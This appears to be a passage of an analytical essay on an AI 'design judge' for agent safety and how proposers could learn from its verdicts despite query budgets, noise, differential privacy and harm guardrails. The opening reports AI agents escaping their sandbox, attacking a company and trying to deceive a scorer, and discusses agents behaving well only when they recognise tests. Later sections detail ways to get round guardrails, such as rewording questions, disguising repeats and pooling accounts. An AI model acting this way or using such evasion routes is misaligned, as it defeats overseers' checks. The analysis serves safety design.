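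Researchers can partly separate these explanations. If competence explains the result, cheating should increase on tasks that are too hard to finish honestly. Something like this may have happened in July 2026, when, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI's agents working on a difficult cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. If test recognition explains the result, behaviour should be worse in real use than in tests. To compare weaker and stronger models fairly, researchers also need to give them identical problems. For this kind of study, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of older reinforcement-learning safety puzzles into text in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They did so because people have mostly discovered reward hacking after the fact, in systems that are hard to experiment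 on.

A judge that only reads designs avoids part of this problem, because the agent doesn't exist yet and can't notice that it's being checked. But Scientist AI would have to learn how agents behave from existing evidence, much of which is test results. If agents of a certain kind have always behaved well in tests because they recognised the tests, the Predictor might predict that the next one will behave well everywhere. Its operators would do better to ask what an agent would do in ordinary use when it believed nobody was watching, though there would be less data to answer that with.

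### Whether safe and capable agents are what people want

Someone who favours a design judge could accept everything above and call it good news, since people want the search to find agents that are both safe and capable. The chemistry team would get a laboratory agent that works well and doesn't cause accidents, and a more capable agent that is equally unlikely to do harm is a better product.

This reply is strong if designs that pass are actually safe and the people who build the agent keep the features that made it pass. The second condition may be hard to enforce. Once the chemistry team has a good agent with a one-day planning period, it can set the period back to a month without asking anyone. The verdict covered the design the team submitted, but most of what the team learned about code and training would still work in designs that would have failed.

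Competition can also increase the total risk even when each agent is safer. Suppose a company would release 100 agents even without the judge, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is 0.1. If the judge helps the company find designs with half the risk, the number falls to 0.05. But if the company, its customers and its regulators also treat the passes as grounds for releasing 1,000 agents, the number rises to 0.5. Rivals might then hurry to catch up, with or without a judge of their own, and a verdict on one design wouldn't normally account for harm from rivals' agents.

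The problem is most serious for agents that can help build other AI systems. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. It is also the first model OpenAI has released publicly to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. Even if its low cheating rate reflects real safety, the model could speed up work on later models that are less safe.

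Whether the judge helps or hurts then depends on what companies would have done without it. If they would have built equally capable agents at the same pace, the judge replaces dangerous agents with safer ones, and the reply holds. If they were holding back because they couldn't tell which agents were safe, the verdicts would remove that reason for caution and speed up the race.

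## Whether limits on questioning can contain the leak and keep the judge useful

Operators who worry about speeding up the race could keep the judge but limit what a proposer learns from it. They could restrict how often it gives certain answers, add random errors, refuse some kinds of question or cap the total number of questions. Statisticians and geneticists have used most of these limits to protect hidden data, but the guarantees these limits offer apply only partly to a judge of agent designs.

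### Counting surprises

The 2^k bound allows for every possible sequence of verdicts. If the operators rule out most sequences in advance, the transcript holds much less information. Suppose the proposer has to submit a prediction with each design, and the judge says only whether the prediction was right and stops answering after five wrong ones.

Anyone who knows which predictions were wrong can then reconstruct the whole transcript, because each prediction depends only on the earlier verdicts and on what the proposer already knew. With 1,000 verdicts, there is one way to have no surprises, 1,000 ways to have one, 499,500 ways to have two, and about 8.25 trillion ways to have five. Adding up all the cases gives

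$$\log_2 \sum_{j=0}^{5} \binom{1000}{j} \;\approx\; 42.9$$

so the 1,000 verdicts hold at most about 43 bits.

Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in SparseValidate, a method for analysts who test many ideas on one hidden dataset. The analyst can ask any yes-or-no question about the data, such as whether a pattern found in other data fails to appear in it. The method stops after a set number of questions or a set number of yeses, whichever comes first. The proof covers any yes-or-no question, however complicated, so the method suits a judge of agent designs.

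Suppose that with made-up verdicts the chance b of a dangerous outcome is one in a billion, and that with real verdicts the operators want to keep the chance below one in a thousand. The number of verdicts they can give depends heavily on how many surprises they allow.

| Surprises before the judge stops | Verdicts the operators can give |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 1,413 |
| 3 | 181 |
| 5 | 42 |
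| No limit | 19 |

A proposer allowed one surprise could still filter blindly by predicting a fail every time until the first pass, which would be its one surprise. So the limit allows blind filtering but prevents much more efficient methods.

When a proposer repeatedly halves a range, passes and fails are about equally likely, so half its predictions are wrong and it reaches five surprises after about ten questions. It would do better to approach each boundary in small steps. To copy the rule with 100 weighted features, for example, it can raise one feature in up to 200 small steps, predicting a pass each time, and be surprised only once, when the design fails.

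After 1,000 questions and five surprises, the proposer knows five of the 100 weights, each to within half a percent of its range. That is about 38 bits of information, close to the maximum of 43. With 1,000 unrestricted verdicts, it could have copied the whole rule to within 0.1%.

The limit is also hard on honest users who are still learning. The chemistry team presumably expected its first two designs to pass, but both failed, so it would have used two of its five surprises before any design passed.

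### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method called Thresholdout, which corrects an analyst's result when it is wrong. Analysts often split their data into a training set for building a model and a holdout set for checking it. If they check many versions against the same holdout set, they gradually fit the model to that set's chance patterns too, and the check no longer reliably shows how well the model would do on new data.

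With Thresholdout, the analyst never sees the holdout set directly. For each quantity the analyst asks about, the method compares the training and holdout averages. If they are close, it returns the training average, which the analyst already had, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. It also adds noise to the threshold. When the allowance runs out, the method stops answering.

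Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 made-up records, half for training and half for the holdout set. Each record had 10,000 attributes drawn at random from a bell curve and a random label of +1 or −1, each equally likely. The attributes had nothing to do with the labels, so no model could label new records correctly more than half the time.

The simulated analyst measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label in each of the two sets. It kept attributes whose correlations had the same sign in both sets and were at least 0.01 in magnitude, the size that chance typically produces with 10,000 records. It then took up to 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set and built a model that predicted the label from their sum, with each attribute weighted +1 or −1.

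With an ordinary holdout set, the model's measured accuracy averaged more than 63% on both sets over 100 runs, although its true accuracy was 50%.

The false result arises because about 500 of the 10,000 attributes (5%) meet both conditions by luck. On average, each of these has a correlation of about 0.015 with the labels in the holdout set. Together they shift the sum toward the right label by about 7.6. The sum's random variation has a standard deviation of about 22.4, so the shift is 0.34 standard deviations, which gives the right answer 63% of the time.

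With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the analyst barely overfitted the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four percentage points. In a second test, Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a slight real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good model. (They used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so these results don't come with the formal guarantee.)

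A proposer can make the analyst's mistake with a judge. If it asks about thousands of small design changes and combines those that pass, the resulting agent may fit the judge's errors. A method like Thresholdout would make this less likely.

But Thresholdout is meant to let real patterns through, as it did in the second test. If long planning periods make agents dangerous, a proposer could still learn that, and such patterns make verdicts useful for design. The guarantee also depends on averages, which a single record out of 10,000 can hardly change. A verdict on an agent design is not such an average, and a single experiment in Scientist AI's data might decide it.

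### Deliberate errors

Operators could also make some verdicts wrong on purpose. Suppose the code around the Predictor flips each verdict with a probability of one quarter. If passes and fails are equally likely, each verdict then carries

$$1 - H(\tfrac{1}{4}) \;\approx\; 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

where H is the average information in a yes-or-no answer. A thousand verdicts would carry at most about 190 bits on average, but a quarter of all dangerous designs would pass, which is unacceptable for a safety check.

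A safer version would only change passes to fails, so that a pass could be trusted as much as before. To reduce the information to the same 0.19 bits per verdict, the code would have to fail two-thirds of the designs that should pass. An honest team with a safe design would then usually get a fail and could not tell whether it was real.

Errors of this kind do little to stop filtering. If one candidate in a million deserves to pass, the automated proposer needs three million candidates on average instead of one million, which takes 75 nights instead of 25. The judge still passes only designs that deserve to pass.

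A proposer could also cancel out the noise by submitting the same design repeatedly. If the code flips a quarter of verdicts at random, the majority of 25 answers is wrong 0.3% of the time. If the code only changes passes to fails, a safe design gets at least one pass in ten attempts 98% of the time. The operators can prevent this by storing each altered verdict and returning it whenever someone resubmits the same design.

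A proposer can disguise a repeat by changing a comment in the code, which makes a different file but the same agent. No program can always tell whether two other programs behave the same way, so the operators can't catch every disguised repeat. Different designs can also serve as repeats, because a proposer can average the verdicts on many agents with nearly the same settings.

*A community effort to protect genomic data sharing, collaboration and outsourcing* describes a contest to protect beacons, the services that answer yes-or-no questions about genetic databases. The organizers built a beacon with 500 genomes and asked entrants to keep as many answers correct as possible while limiting an attacker's detection power to 0.6. Detection power is the share of people in the database whom an attacker would correctly identify as being in it, so a successful entry could still let an attacker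 identify up to 60% of them.

### What differential privacy would guarantee

Differential privacy is the standard way of measuring how much protection noise gives. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one record in the data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record,

$$P(\text{output} \mid S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{output} \mid S')$$

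The guarantee weakens in a predictable way as answers accumulate, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. In the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so k answers together have a total of kε. Dwork and colleagues also give a better rule for small values of ε. If we allow a small probability δ for exceptions, the total is

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

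For 1,000 answers with an ε of 0.01 each, the simple rule gives a total ε of 10, so one record could change the probability of a transcript by a factor of up to about 22,000. With a δ of one in a million, the better rule gives a total ε of about 1.76, or a factor of about six.

Differential privacy works well for averages over many records. But if one record can decide a pass-or-fail verdict, an ε of 0.01 means the code must flip the verdict 49.75% of the time, which makes the verdict little better than a coin toss. Flipping a quarter of verdicts gives an ε of about 1.1 per verdict, and over a thousand verdicts that offers no meaningful protection. Code that errs only towards fail can't meet the definition for any ε, because it never passes a design that should fail.

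Another problem is that differential privacy hides individual records, such as one patient's genome, while the operators want to hide general facts about which agents are safe. A proposer wants those facts and doesn't care about any particular record in the judge's training data.

### Withholding answers at random

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measure more directly how much the answers help a user with a forbidden question. They count only information that makes the user more confident in a forbidden conclusion, such as how to make a weapon.

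Their method sometimes returns an empty answer, regardless of what the real answer would have been. If the most that one answer could leak is L bits and the operators allow ε bits per answer (ε now measures information), the method returns the real answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right)$$

Over k questions, the total leak is at most kε bits, plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero if every answer follows from a single underlying truth by a fixed rule, which is roughly how a consistent judge works. But the theorem assumes the questions are fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly cover a proposer who picks each question after seeing the last answer.

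Honest users lose the same fraction of answers as everyone else. If each verdict could leak one bit and the operators want to limit the leak from 1,000 questions to 20 bits, the judge can answer only one question in fifty. The proposer then gets about as many verdicts as it would under a simple cap of 20, but it can't choose which questions get answered.

### Barring some questions or taking them all at once

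Limits on the kind of question reduce the judge's usefulness less when the barred questions have few honest uses. Barring existence questions stops a proposer from reading out a design bit by bit, and barring comparisons makes gradual improvement harder. Neither limit stops a proposer from copying a simple rule by asking about one design at a time.

Some barred questions would have important honest uses, though. For example, Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help answer whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe. Researchers could try to answer this by checking designs one at a time, but no number of failures would prove that a safe design doesn't exist.

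The operators could also require the proposer to submit all its designs before receiving any verdicts, so that it can't use one verdict to choose the next question. With adaptive questions, the chemistry team can find its longest passing planning period, somewhere between one day and 30, in at most five tries. In a single batch, it would need 28 designs, one for every period in between.

If the operators allow a second batch, the team needs only nine designs. It can use five in the first batch to split the range into six groups of no more than five periods each, then four in the second to find the right period within the group identified by the first batch. A rule that allows one batch a month would therefore slow an adaptive search but not prevent it.

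Batching also does little to stop a proposer from copying a simple rule. To copy the 100-feature rule to within about 1%, a proposer can submit 10,000 designs, covering 100 values of each feature. With adaptive questions, it would need about 660. The automated proposer could submit either number in a night.

Batching doesn't stop a readout either, unless the operators also restrict what the questions can say. A proposer could submit a thousand statements of the form "The first passing design in numerical order has a 0 in position 17", each with a different position. All of them are about the same design, so the answers spell it out even though no question depends on the answer to another. The proposer can't do this if it has to fill in a fixed form with one complete design.

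A single batch of verdicts still gives the proposer as many bits as the same number of adaptive verdicts. The team can study the results and build something that wasn't in the batch. To prevent this, the operators would need a way to enforce a rule that people may build only the exact designs that passed.

With only one batch, the main drawback for an honest team is that it can't correct a mistake and then check the correction, as safety work often involves doing. SecureBio could have reported that the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, but it couldn't have confirmed that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

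### Query budgets

The simplest limit is to cap the number of questions. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* recommends that beacon operators set usage quotas and explicitly forbid users from identifying people. For more sensitive data, it suggests requiring users to register or get approval, because named users have more to lose if they break the rules.

A quota protects people only if it is smaller than the number of questions an attack needs. Al Aziz, Ghasemi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* that even the original attack worked with a limited number of queries. Later attacks needed far fewer queries.

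Beacon operators at least know what an attacker is trying to find out, so they can base a budget on it. *The Portuguese Beacon* sets out the statistical test behind these attacks, which compares how likely the answers would be with and without the target in the database. If a variant would get a yes only 22% of the time without the target, each yes multiplies the odds that the target is in the database by about 4.5, and three such answers multiply them by about 94. In principle, an operator could do the same calculation for each person in the database and stop answering before the odds got too high.

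The operators of a design judge couldn't do this, because they don't know which agent the proposer is looking for. They would have to count every verdict as potentially helpful to the proposer, which would make the budget very small. A cap of 19 verdicts, for instance, would stop the chemistry team halfway through its forty rounds.

A monthly quota limits the leak less than it seems to, because what the proposer learns in January is still useful in December unless the judge has changed. Forty questions a month is 480 a year, well over what the proposer would need to copy a rule with 20 features.

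Users can also pool their answers. If each account gets 20 questions, a company with 100 accounts gets 2,000, enough to copy the 100-feature rule to within one part in a million. The accounts could belong to subsidiaries, contractors or customers who sell their transcripts. Honest scientists also pool results when they publish them.

The operators could set one budget for all users, but then one busy team could use it up, and a hostile team could do so deliberately. Checking identities is more practical, especially if only a few dozen organizations can use the judge. The operators could then give each company one budget and make its managers legally responsible for any sharing. This would deter pooling, though private pooling would be hard to detect.

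### Harm checks on single answers

A numerical budget treats all questions alike. Scientist AI's guardrail instead withholds an answer if releasing it would add too much risk, so in principle it could allow many harmless questions and stop a few dangerous ones.

The guardrail applies its threshold to each answer separately. Bengio and colleagues allow the context to include earlier queries but don't require it. Their safety analysis measures the risk of the whole deployment, but the guardrail has no rule for adding up the risk across answers and stopping when the total gets too high.

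Suppose the guardrail blocks any single answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than 0.01, and answering each of the proposer's questions would raise them by 0.009. The guardrail approves every answer. If the increases add up, a thousand answers raise the log-odds by 9, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 8,100. A risk of one in a million becomes about 0.8%. The same guardrail would block the thousand answers if it had to approve them as a package.

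Operators could divide the total allowance that Bengio and colleagues suggest, either equally or as questions come in. If an allowance of 1 is divided equally among 1,000 answers, each gets 0.001, so the guardrail would refuse every question in the example. With a running total, the guardrail would answer 111 questions and then stop. Bengio and colleagues also mention resetting the total for each episode of use, but a proposer could exploit this by starting new episodes. They add that someone must first show how the risks of single answers relate to the total.

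Giving the guardrail the proposer's history wouldn't solve the problem on its own. After 999 answers, the thousandth may still add only 0.009 to the risk, so a check on the added risk alone would approve it even with a perfect record of the earlier questions and answers. The code also has to add up the increases.

Another weakness is that the guardrail compares releasing an answer with silence on that question alone, even though a proposer can ask the same thing in several ways. If the system would answer a reworded version, refusing the original prevents almost no harm, so the added risk of answering it is close to zero. The same is true of the reworded version. The guardrail could therefore approve both, although refusing both would keep the information from the proposer.

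The record has to be in the surrounding code, because the Predictor has no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues consider this lack of memory a safety feature, since a Predictor with hidden goals couldn't carry out a plan that required it to remember earlier queries. They also require the surrounding code to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, and a running total could easily meet that requirement.

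It is harder to give the Predictor enough history to recognize a dangerous combination. Queries have a maximum length, and a thousand designs at a megabyte each would take up a gigabyte. The code would have to summarize them, and a summary might leave out the detail that connects two questions. A plain total takes little space, but it can't distinguish a thousand unrelated questions from a thousand steps toward one agent.

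Refusals also reveal information, so a proposer could use them as a second kind of verdict and search along the boundary between questions the judge answers and questions it refuses. With a running total of risk, the point at which the judge stops answering also reveals roughly how risky the earlier questions were.

The operators can limit what refusals reveal by reporting every refusal as a fail. Each response then carries at most one bit, and the proposer can't tell whether a design was dangerous to build or just dangerous to discuss. An honest team can't tell either, so it might abandon a safe design. If the operators base refusals only on things the proposer already knows, such as how many questions it has asked, the refusals reveal nothing new. But then the guardrail can't respond to what the answers contain, which was its advantage over a simple quota.

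### The cost to honest research

All of these limits would interfere with work Scientist AI is supposed to do. As a guardrail, it might have to check thousands of actions a day for one busy agent, so a budget of a few dozen questions would be too small. Operators would have to exempt these checks, and a proposer could then learn which behaviour passes by having a test agent propose one action after another.

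Safety researchers also need to follow up surprising results, as the chemistry team did when it traced its failures to the planning period. A company looking for the most capable agent that passes the safety checks would ask the same questions in the same order.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that this conflict applies to any method that limits the leak of forbidden information, not just their own. Under such a method, an honest user can learn a lot from an answer only if what they want to know doesn't follow from the forbidden information, or if the answer makes people more confident in something harmless. A researcher asking about hospital hygiene might meet one of these conditions, but someone asking how far ahead a laboratory agent can safely plan doesn't if the operators are trying to keep that figure from a competitor.

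Operators could therefore give trusted researchers a larger budget, and rely on contracts and inspections to control what they do with the answers. The limit on surprises is probably the most useful for this purpose, because a team that understands its designs can have many of them checked and rarely reach the limit. But it also favours whoever can already predict the judge best. A university group new to the subject might reach five surprises in a week, while a leading AI company with its own safety model could get hundreds of confirmations before it was wrong five times. The bound on what the company learns would be just as tight, but its starting chance b of reaching a dangerous agent would be much higher.
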